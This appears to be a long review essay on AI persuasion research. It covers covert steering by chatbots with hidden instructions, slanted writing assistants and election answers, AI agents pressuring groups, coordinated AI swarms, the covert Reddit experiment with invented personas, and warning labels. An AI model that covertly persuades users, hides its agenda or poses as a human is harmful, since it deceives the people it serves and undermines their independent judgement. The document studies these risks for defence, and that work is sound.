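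The chatbots were more influential than ordinary people paid on commission. Their lead over professional advisers is less certain, because only 200 investors talked to a professional. When chatbots and professionals both promoted the worse fund, the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

Most investors sent the chatbot a single message, so steering them did not take a long conversation. The most common argument concerned fees. Each fund had one fee lower than the other's, so an adviser could argue for either without saying anything false. People given bad advice were only slightly less satisfied with it than those given good advice (3.75 against 4.08 out of 5, for the chatbot with no stated interest).

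### Did disclosing the interest help?

Greubel and colleagues found no sign that people trusted the chatbot less when it came from a bank that could profit from their choice, although they had expected this. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, disclosing the bank's involvement raised the share of correct choices by 0.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about eight points.

But the disclosure was vague. Investors knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on which fund they chose. They did not know which fund would trigger the bonus, so they could not tell whether the advice was against their interests. The result is weak evidence about the effect of a notice that names the product the adviser earns money from.

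The labels in the book experiments did name the products, and participants were also warned that the chatbot would promote some books. The share choosing a sponsored book fell by only 5.7 percentage points. That fall could be chance, since the published standard errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one. The comparison is also weakened because the researchers tested the labelled version in a separate study, a few weeks after the unlabelled one.

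Explaining the experiment to participants afterwards had a small but clear effect on their choices. Salvi and colleagues told them its purpose and which books had been sponsored, then let them reconsider whether to take the dollar instead of their book. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, compared with 1.2 points in the search-engine group.

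The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels. They may have understood that someone had paid to promote a book, but not that the chatbot was promoting it by describing it more favourably than the others.

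## How much influence do models have in everyday use?

A model's influence on public opinion depends on how many people have conversations in which it could persuade them, and on how much their views change. The experiments on political persuasion mostly measured how much views change, because researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. When Velez and colleagues let people use a chatbot for their own purposes for eight weeks, hidden persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of one open argument. Models may also influence people without anyone intending it, by suggesting slanted text or tailoring their answers to a user's politics.

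### Eight weeks with a hidden persuader

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues wanted to know whether a company could steer its users less obviously.

The researchers built their own chatbot platform, with web search, voice and a phone version, so people could use it much as they would use ChatGPT or Claude. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences. For four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do tasks on the platform, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, so they would get used to it. Average trust in the platform rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

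The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income. Another 1,106 used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, and ended with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The hidden instruction allowed the model to bring up basic income only when a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes, automation or poverty. The model could then mention it in passing and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

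Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it relates to many everyday topics. They expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then gave all three groups an economics story in the platform's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had encountered basic income, but the model had raised it in only about 3.4% of their conversations.

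The hidden arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (SD; 95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.069), or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. When the researchers treated one question as a ballot, the hidden arguments shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

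### Why the effect was so small

Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Overall, the open conversation had 10.6 times the effect of the hidden arguments (0.36 SD against 0.034 SD). If the hidden arguments affected only the 60% of people who met the topic, their average effect on those people was 0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD. The open conversation's effect was still about 6.3 times as large, so limited exposure accounts for a factor of only about 1.7.

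This calculation assumes that the hidden instruction changed people's views only through conversations that mentioned basic income. Dividing by 0.51 instead, as Velez and colleagues did, gives 0.068 SD, which is still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

The two models on the platform were capable of persuading people. In a separate paid experiment, one conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5. During the familiarisation period, the researchers also paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a similar hidden instruction to present social media favourably. This moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD of that shift remained three weeks later.

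A passing mention probably contains too little information to persuade many people. The sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation in the stealth group, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had given the model an opening to raise basic income in the 24 hours before it, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, compared with 0.087 SD when the window was a week. This evidence is only suggestive, because people who talk about money and work just before a survey may differ from those who don't.

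Repetition did not seem to make the model more persuasive either. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many chances the model would have to persuade them. The third with the most predicted chances had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their attitudes moved no further. However, two brief mentions are a weak test of what years of repetition could do.

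Some users sensed that something was wrong. The stealth group rated the platform as slightly more biased and more persuasive than the control group did, by about 0.12 SD, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would have to raise politics more often or argue harder to have a larger effect, and would then be easier to catch.

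Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which could have put them on guard. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers did not train the models to persuade. They cancelled a planned second survey because the effect was so small, which means nobody knows how long it lasted.

### How often do people discuss politics with a chatbot?

Other political topics would have given the model even fewer chances to persuade users. On Velez and colleagues' platform, 1.8% of conversations concerned economic problems, compared with 0.7% for the war in Iran, 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. They also cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, about six weeks before the midterm elections. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, about 0.51% concerned elections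 or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

The small share of conversations about elections is compatible with surveys that seem to show much heavier political use. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on how pollsters ask. If 0.51% of conversations concern elections, someone who has ten conversations a week will discuss an election about once every 20 weeks. About half of American adults use chatbots, as McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, so even a rare topic can reach millions of people.

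### The cost of persuading a voter

A campaign that doesn't own a popular chatbot has to find people willing to talk to one. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates what this would cost. It uses a two-step account of persuasion from the political scientist John Zaller, in which a person must receive a message before they can accept it. Most experiments guarantee that people receive the message and measure only whether they accept it.

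In one experiment, Claude and a video of a human advocate each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay lower college fees. The increase was about 13 percentage points immediately afterwards and about 5 points a month later.

The researchers bought advertisements from Meta, the owner of Facebook, inviting people to chat, to find out how much each conversation would cost. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. Including five cents for computing, each conversation cost $3.68. If each one raises the chance of support by 5 percentage points, a campaign needs 20 conversations to gain one supporter, which cost about $74.

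| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an advertisement on Meta | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the paid research site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

A "persuaded voter" here is someone who comes to support a policy, which may not change how they vote.

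The chatbots look cheaper only because Chen and colleagues assumed that the advertisements would keep just 1% of the effect measured in a survey. They had asked 12 experts how much of a video's survey effect would remain when people saw it on YouTube, and 1% was the lowest answer. At the median answer of 14%, the advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The researchers assumed that the chatbots would keep their full effect. If the chatbots also kept only 14%, they would cost between $340 and $530 per voter.

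Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated the chatbots' effect, because people who came through Meta engaged less than paid participants. More persuasive models alone would not close the gap. In the later comparison with campaign videos, newer chatbots had about one and a half times the effect of a video. The same advantage here would cut the chatbots' cost for a given effect by about a third.

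Chatbot campaigns would also be hard to expand. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73 sent the chatbot two or more messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million adults would gain about 57,000 supporters. A company with a popular chatbot doesn't face this problem, since it already has users.

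### Is the real-world influence small?

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if models were as persuasive in politics as they are in experiments, the 2026 midterm elections should have shown some sign of it. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% replied. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters the campaign targeted.

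Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. OpenAI's first report on these operations covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how widely such operations spread.

The reply rate is the most informative of these figures because it directly measures how many people a campaign chatbot reaches. The election results are much weaker evidence, since polls can be wrong for many reasons and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. An AI-generated video also can't answer a viewer's objections, so we can learn little about conversations from its failure.

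Simon likewise argues that persuasion is easier than getting someone's attention or shifting a view they already hold. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, defines persuasion more broadly, to include building relationships and shaping mass opinion. He places current systems somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional, and gives more weight to their limited visible impact than to the experiments. But he adds that experiments may understate what models can do, partly because ethics rules restrict the tactics researchers can test.

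One argument against the influence being small is that the field experiment covered a single policy. A company could favour one party across many subjects, which would give its chatbot more opportunities to influence people. Velez and colleagues accept this but respond that a broad slant would also give outside auditors more chances to detect it. They also expect smaller effects on polarised issues, where people's opinions are firmer.

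A small average effect can still matter when very many people use the same chatbot. Suppose an election has a million voters, 400,000 of them use one chatbot, and it moves 1% of those users from one candidate to the other. That changes 4,000 votes and shifts the margin by 8,000, or 0.8 percentage points, which is enough to decide a very close race. The 1% matches the field experiment's estimate for basic income, but the true effect there could be zero, and views of a well-known candidate would probably be harder to move. The example doesn't show that chatbots are already deciding elections.

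### Slanted writing assistants

A writing assistant suggests text on whatever the user is writing about, so it can produce political opinions without the user starting a conversation about politics. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "latent persuasion" for influence that happens because a model produces some opinions more often than others. This influence can be unintended, and even the developers may not know about it.

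In one experiment, 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, while others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early model, with hidden instructions to favour one side. Whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second, it suggested how their text might continue, and they could accept the suggestion word by word. Both the posts and the writers' answers to a later survey shifted towards the side the assistant was told to favour.

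Jakesch and colleagues made the slant strong to see what such an assistant could do. With simpler instructions, the model tended to agree with writers who had argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers added a reminder of the slant just before the writer's latest sentence. An ordinary assistant has no such reminder and may mostly extend the opinion the writer started with.

Later work found the same kind of shift on more contentious subjects. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* summarises two preregistered experiments from 2026 with 2,582 people, whose attitudes moved towards the position of a biased writing assistant. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes among the issues.

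A model can influence people without getting them to accept ideas they dislike. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant chose which ideas they saw. Someone with mixed feelings about the death penalty might sincerely agree with three points against it and never be prompted to think of one in favour. The researchers compare this to how news organisations influence which issues the public considers important. They caution that their study doesn't strictly establish cause and effect.

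AI writing help may also affect readers. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) compared how people perceived writers when reading the writers' own words and when reading AI-assisted text that the same writers had edited and approved. The paper argues that even modest distortions could add up across billions of requests for writing help.

### Do models lean to one side by default?

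Most larger models lean slightly to the left on average, according to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026). *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found a similar pattern in ChatGPT. The researchers gave it statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters and then asked eight questions on other topics. Its answers varied with the politics those statements implied. When it had no information about a user, its answers were most like those it gave to left-leaning users.

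Much larger differences appear when researchers force a model to choose. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), based on a TechCrunch report, describes a test by the design studio Convovo covering nearly 500 midterm races. Convovo told two models to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%.

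A forced choice can make a slight preference look extreme, since a model that barely favours one party could still pick that party nearly every time. OpenAI objected that Convovo's test used an interface for software developers and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The test still suggests that two popular models could push voters in opposite directions if users insisted on an answer.

Users might also resist a slanted answer by arguing with it. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, reports that people who discussed everyday questions with a model, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise, argued less and changed their minds more if they believed it was a chatbot than if they believed it was a person. This was apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a chatbot. But Chen and colleagues found that Claude was equally persuasive on immigration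 policy whether it identified itself as an AI or as a human, possibly because people defend their political opinions regardless of who challenges them.

### Election answers that depend on the user

ChatGPT can use earlier conversations to tailor its answers, so two voters may get different replies to the same question. Researchers at Princeton University tested this between 31 October and 3 November 2026, in the last days before the midterms. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, and each installed a browser extension that sent ChatGPT election questions from their own account.

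The extension sent ChatGPT every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. It repeated questions within each setting because ChatGPT's wording varies even when nothing else changes. Two AI models from different companies then rated the political slant of each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side). Neither model was shown whether memory had been on.

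With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since their tone and sources did not differ substantially. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote made an outright recommendation. According to CITP Blog, these results are preliminary and the numbers may change.

The 0.10 SD figure can't be compared with the 0.034 SD from the field experiment, because it measures slant in the answers rather than change in people's attitudes. The Princeton researchers did not test whether reading the answers changed anyone's opinion. If the slant does affect readers, it would tend to reinforce the views of both Democrats and Republicans, which could deepen their disagreement without moving many votes from one party to the other.

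## What happens when a persuasive model enters a group discussion?

A group can often decide better than its members would alone, because members can correct or outvote someone who is mistaken. This protection weakens when the same misleading model has influenced everyone. Experiments have shown that people feel pressure to agree with several AI agents that share an opinion, and that they rarely recognise an AI member of a text chat. Researchers have hardly tested what happens when an AI member misleads a group that must reach a decision together.

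### Nine votes and one bad influence

Suppose nine people vote on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, and each has a 60% chance of getting it right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so knowing that one person is wrong tells you nothing about the others. The majority is right whenever at least five of the nine are right. Adding up the chances of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine correct votes gives

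P = Σ C(9, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(9−*k*), for *k* = 5 to 9, ≈ 0.73

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of nine. The group is right about 73% of the time, which is 13 points better than any of its members.

If all nine consult the same misleading model, and it lowers each person's chance of being right to 45%, the same formula puts the group's chance at 38%. Accuracy falls by 15 percentage points for each member and by 35 for the group.

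| Whom the model misleads | Each person's chance of being right | Majority's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60% | 73% |
| Three of the nine | 45% for those three, 60% for the rest | 62% |
| All nine | 45% | 38% |

A larger group would do even worse, because when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes a wrong result more likely. With 101 voters, the majority's chance of being right falls from about 98% to about 16%.

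In the quiz experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, deceptive arguments lowered people's accuracy from 70.2% to 55.1%, so a loss of 15 points is realistic. If every question were equally hard, the accuracy of a majority vote among nine such people would fall from 90% to 62%. Voting would still help them a little, since each person stayed above 50%.

Errors are correlated when the same cause leads many people into the same mistake. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share, though it can cancel out scattered ones. The calculation above is fairly optimistic because the nine people still make up their own minds after hearing the model. If they copied its answer, their nine votes would contain no more information than a single vote, and the group would be right exactly as often as the model.

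### Why discussion can help or hurt

Members who talk before they vote have a chance to find the error. De Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, draw on a theory by the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber that human reasoning evolved to persuade others and to check what they say. People tend to look for evidence that supports their own view. This is a weakness when they think alone, but it can be useful in a group whose members disagree and want the truth, because each member builds the best case for one side and the others look for its faults.

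Group discussion can correct a shared error only if somebody disagrees. Suppose everyone at a residents' meeting about a new car park has asked the same chatbot what it will cost and been given the same wrong figure. Each person then hears that figure from several neighbours who seem to have found it separately. A resident who had read the council's budget could correct the others, but only by speaking up against what looks like a consensus.

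Psychologists distinguish two ways a group influences its members. Informational influence means taking other people's opinions as evidence about what is true. Normative influence means going along with others to meet their expectations or fit in. A resident who thinks "they can't all be wrong about the cost" is under informational influence, and one who doubts the figure but goes along to avoid seeming difficult is under normative influence.

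A language model can influence a group by supplying claims that members accept as evidence, as it does in a private conversation. It can also join the discussion as an apparent member, or persuade a few people whose agreement then puts pressure on the rest. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* that the number of AI agents holding an opinion does not indicate how accurate it is, because one person can easily set up many agents that draw on the same source.

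### Agreeing with several agents

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same, obviously wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors about a third of the time. Three actors were enough to produce nearly the full effect, and participants conformed much less when one other person agreed with them.

Song and colleagues tested whether AI agents could create similar pressure. Their 94 participants discussed two social issues with one, three or five agents, which agreed with them on one issue and disagreed on the other. The researchers kept the arguments the same and changed only how many agents presented them. Participants felt more pressure from several agents than from one and moved further towards the agents' view. When the agents already agreed with them, participants' own views became more extreme.

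Five agents were no more persuasive than three, and more people in the five-agent group rejected the arguments and shifted their opinions the other way. Because the arguments were the same in every group, the larger shift with three agents can't have come from extra information. But the questions were about opinions, so the experiment did not test misleading content.

People also follow bots they know are bots. *Social Conformity to Bots* (2026) reports an experiment from 2022 with 72 people at Heidelberg University, who took a quiz alone and then again while seeing the answers of three simple scripted bots. The instructions identified the other players as bots, though each had a nickname and a computer-generated face. Conformity was 63.4% on factual questions and 22.9% on economic policy.

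The factual score is the share of possible switches towards the bots' answer that a participant made, minus the share of possible switches away from it. Someone who switched to the bots' answer on 7 of 10 questions where they had first disagreed, and abandoned it on 1 of 10 where they had first agreed, would score 60%. Switching to a right answer counts the same as switching to a wrong one, so the score doesn't show how many people the bots misled. Participants had 10 seconds per question the second time, down from 20, which may have encouraged copying. When asked afterwards to describe the other players, 90% of participants did not mention that those players were bots.

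Mixed groups of people and models may be more influential than groups of people alone. De Jong and colleagues report that in their earlier experiment, people conformed to a smaller majority when it included a language model. This might be because people treat the model as better informed, in which case a model that is wrong would make a wrong majority more convincing.

### Agents that argue against the truth

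In two experiments, AI agents argued for false answers, although no human group had to reach a joint decision in either. In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people discussed a factual statement and a matter of opinion with three agents based on GPT-4o. One factual statement was "Koalas belong to the bear family", which is false. The agents took sides according to the participant's first answer, so an agent assigned to oppose someone who was right had to argue for the wrong answer.

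Participants rated their view from −50 to +50 at the start and after each of four rounds of messages. In one condition, all three agents opposed them throughout. In another, one agent opposed them and two agreed. In the last, a single opponent gradually won over the other two agents.

Across the three conditions, people moved an average of about 9 points away from their first answer on factual statements, but hardly moved on matters of opinion. Facing three opponents from the start changed answers on factual statements more than watching the opposition grow, by between 0.7 and 1.1 SD depending on the round. That comparison counts movement in either direction, but when Lee and Lee counted only movement towards or away from the first answer, the differences between the conditions were not reliable.

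The analysis also combined people who began with the right answer and those who began with the wrong one. Some will have moved towards the truth, so the 9 points do not measure harm. The result does suggest that people are more willing to follow a group of agents on questions of fact, where they can treat agreement as evidence, than on questions of taste or value.

Lu, Lim and Yin (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Large Language Model (LLM)-driven Adversarial Social Influences*, provide the clearest test of misleading content. They asked 176 Americans to judge whether political news stories were real or fake after reading other users' comments. The control group saw three comments by people. A second group also saw three comments by GPT-4o bots, and a third saw the human comments with three bot replies to them. The bots always defended fake stories and cast doubt on real ones.

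Both kinds of bot message made people less accurate, by about 0.25 SD. Lu and colleagues also measured discernment, which is the share of real stories a person called real minus the share of fake stories they called real. It fell by 0.61 SD with the comments and 0.73 SD with the replies. These drops look much larger than the drop in accuracy partly because the researchers calculated discernment once for each person, and a person's overall score varies less than single judgements do.

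The bots did damage mainly on stories that conflicted with the participant's politics. They also made people less willing to share real news, but not more willing to share fake news. An operator may therefore find it easier to bury a true story than to spread a false one.

The control group saw half as many comments as the other groups, and no group saw three extra honest comments, so the experiment can't separate the effect of false arguments from the effect of a longer thread. Participants also judged each story on their own, without a live discussion.

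### AI members that people don't recognise

A group can't treat an AI member with special caution if nobody knows it is there. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, placed undisclosed AI members in three-person text chats. Each of the 905 participants chatted with two other people, one person and one AI, or two AIs. All group members appeared as Kevin, Stuart or Bob.

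The groups had ten minutes to rank items for surviving a winter plane crash, discuss whom a self-driving car should protect, or invent a film plot. The AI members could post about every 25 seconds and did so half the time, or roughly 12 messages per discussion. Supportive AI members encouraged agreement, while contrarian ones questioned whatever the group was settling on.

Participants correctly identified 31% of the AI members as AI, but also thought 28% of the humans were AI. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, found much the same with 786 people, some of whom may also have been in the first sample. People who knew more about AI were no better at telling the difference. Participants tended to suspect teammates who replied quickly or seemed scripted, but these were poor clues. Software could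 identify the AI members very accurately from the same conversations.

Having one contrarian AI in a group lowered psychological safety (the sense that it is safe to speak up or make a mistake) by 0.67 SD compared with all-human groups. Raters who did not know which groups contained AI also scored the discussions with a contrarian AI 0.86 SD lower for quality. A supportive AI raised discussion quality by 0.59 SD but did not reliably change psychological safety.

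But on the survival task, people who had worked with one contrarian AI improved their own rankings by 0.88 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups. Disagreement may have made them reconsider weak choices. The model may also have been able to reproduce the expert answers, since the task is a widely used training exercise. Groups with two supportive AI members also improved on this task, which fits the second explanation. Neither kind of AI reliably improved people's work on the other two tasks.

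The researchers designed both characters to be constructive, so the study did not test misleading content. But if an AI member can make people less comfortable speaking up, a hostile operator could use one to discourage the person who knows the right answer from sharing it, without having to win the argument.

### Changing which arguments a group hears

An AI member can also influence a discussion by choosing what to mention. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) tested a helpful version of this in two experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people. Groups of four or five discussed for ten minutes whether healthcare should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, a bot compared the conversation with a list of arguments gathered from 66 experts, picked one nobody had raised and asked whether the group had considered it.

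In the first experiment, groups with the bot covered an average of 16.2 distinct arguments, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, the averages ranged from 16.2 to 17.4 with the bot, compared with 15.4 without. Responding to one of the bot's suggestions counted as mentioning an argument, so some of the gain may come from people answering the bot.

The bot was most effective when it appeared as a moderator. As an ordinary participant, it had a clear effect in the first experiment but none in the second. Labelling it as AI made no significant difference to how many arguments people raised. The bot did not make participation more equal. In the second experiment, people felt they had less opportunity to contribute and mostly rated the discussion as less representative.

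Vuk and colleagues used a list of arguments for and against, and did not test misleading content. But three short messages changed what people talked about. A bot with a one-sided list could presumably do the same, even if each of its suggestions were true.

The design of a meeting tool may affect how much influence an AI agent has. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 18 pairs of people held video calls with a talking agent that could subtly try to persuade them. Each pair tried three layouts. In one, the agent sat at a virtual table with them and could speak at any time. In another, it sat away from the table and waited for an invitation. In the third, each person had to go to a private room to consult it.

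Pairs evaluated the agent more critically when it was in the shared space, but they also engaged with it out of politeness, which gave it more chances to influence them. With the private room, each person could decide which of the agent's ideas to bring back. People used the agent to strengthen their own side and did not notice its persuasion because it seemed to confirm what they already thought. Eighteen pairs are too few for precise comparisons, and the study did not examine whether false claims spread.

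The private room also resembles colleagues consulting a chatbot before a meeting. If two people return with the same argument from the same model, the others may mistake this for independent agreement.

### Many coordinated accounts

One operator could also fill an online discussion with AI accounts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) defines a swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities, pursue a shared goal and adapt to people's responses with little human oversight. Older bots often repeated the same text on a schedule, which made them easier to detect. A swarm could support the same conclusion with different arguments in different styles.

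Schroeder and colleagues worry most about synthetic consensus, where many seemingly independent accounts create the impression that most people hold a view. This could work through both routes of influence, since readers may take the agreement as evidence and may also be reluctant to disagree with an apparent majority. It would also undermine the independence that makes a crowd's combined judgement accurate. In the example of the nine voters, the swarm would be the shared influence, but each voter would think they had heard from many different people.

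Their article is a warning and does not report an experiment. They say the harms depend on how platforms, advertisers and moderators behave. They also note that 1% of users saw 70% of the content from Russia's 2016 influence operation on Twitter, which had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. AI would make such an operation cheaper and more adaptable, but its operators would still have to reach people outside that small audience.

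*USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) describes research at the University of Southern California in which agents coordinated a propaganda campaign without human direction. Agents that can coordinate posts may still fail to persuade the people who read them. Song and colleagues found that five agents persuaded no better than three, which suggests that adding agents to one conversation soon stops helping. A swarm's main advantage may be that it can enter thousands of conversations at once.

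AI members of a group may not be independent of each other, even when nobody has coordinated them. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that language models conform to wrong answers from a majority of other models, and do so more when the majority belongs to their own group. If a committee lets three AI advisers see each other's answers before consulting them, it may therefore get something closer to one opinion than to three.

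### The covert Reddit experiment

Researchers from the University of Zurich ran the best-known test on a real online community without telling its members. For four months, they used AI accounts to post in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The Decoder reports 1,783 AI comments. Some accounts claimed false identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

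Users of the forum can mark a comment that changed their view. By that measure, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, according to a draft of the findings reported by iAfrica. According to the draft, users also never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

The team decided not to publish the study, so the result is much weaker evidence than a published experiment. Ordinary forum users may reply quickly without trying hard to change anyone's mind, so they are easier to outperform than motivated debaters. Invented personal histories may also have persuaded people when the arguments alone would not have. The accounts deceived people about who was speaking, but the reported success rate doesn't show whether their arguments led anyone to a false belief. Each user decided alone whether to change their view, so the study didn't test group decisions.

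People objected to the experiment on ethical grounds because nobody had agreed to take part and the forum's moderators learned of it only after it had ended. The researchers had also falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent. The moderators complained to the university and opposed publication because they feared it would encourage others to do the same. Reddit banned the accounts. The researchers replied that their findings would help people understand and defend against AI manipulation.

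The university's ethics committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university initially stood by its approval, though the lead researcher received a warning.

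Researchers can study hidden AI members without doing this to a community that hasn't consented. The people in the three-person chats with Kevin, Stuart and Bob also didn't know that some of their teammates were AI, but they had agreed to take part in a study, and the researchers told them about the deception at the end.

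## Do warnings, labels and live alerts protect people?

Warnings can help people resist a chatbot that argues for one side. In recent experiments, telling people that a model might try to persuade them roughly halved its effect on their political attitudes, while telling them only that they were dealing with an AI made little difference. Live alerts can also help, although the largest effect came from an interface that had access to the model's plans. The main drawback of warnings is that they may also make people resist accurate information.

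### Labels that only name the source

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written the message, others saw one saying that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points, and the labels made no significant difference. Support rose 0.1 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), even though 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it.

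Some earlier studies seemed to show that labels matter, partly because they measured people's opinions of the source. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people thought an adviser less competent once they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use or share its advice. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), participants learned halfway through a session that a chatbot had been adapting to their physiological signals. They then rated it less persuasive, but their attitudes moved about as much as before. Everyone learned this at the same point, so tiredness could also explain the lower ratings.

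Labels may matter more for health. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot argued against COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13.8 points among people who thought they were talking to a human, such as a journalist. Every debunking conversation had one label or the other, so the experiment can't show whether the AI label weakened the argument or the false human label strengthened it. The researchers also left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which makes the two groups less comparable.

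The earlier experiment in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, which presented a debunking model as either an AI or a human expert, found no such difference across a wider range of beliefs. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may weigh the source more carefully when their health is at stake, or may have become warier of chatbots since that experiment. If the AI label did make the chatbot less persuasive in their study, the label was harmful, because the chatbot was correcting false beliefs.

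### Warnings about the aim

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a one-paragraph warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt these models to persuade or manipulate, and that a model may emphasise one side of an issue.

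In the first experiment, 1,992 people talked with GPT-4.1 about housing policy. In the second, 1,216 people each talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage. The model argued against each person's first answer, or for a randomly chosen side if that answer was near the middle of the scale.

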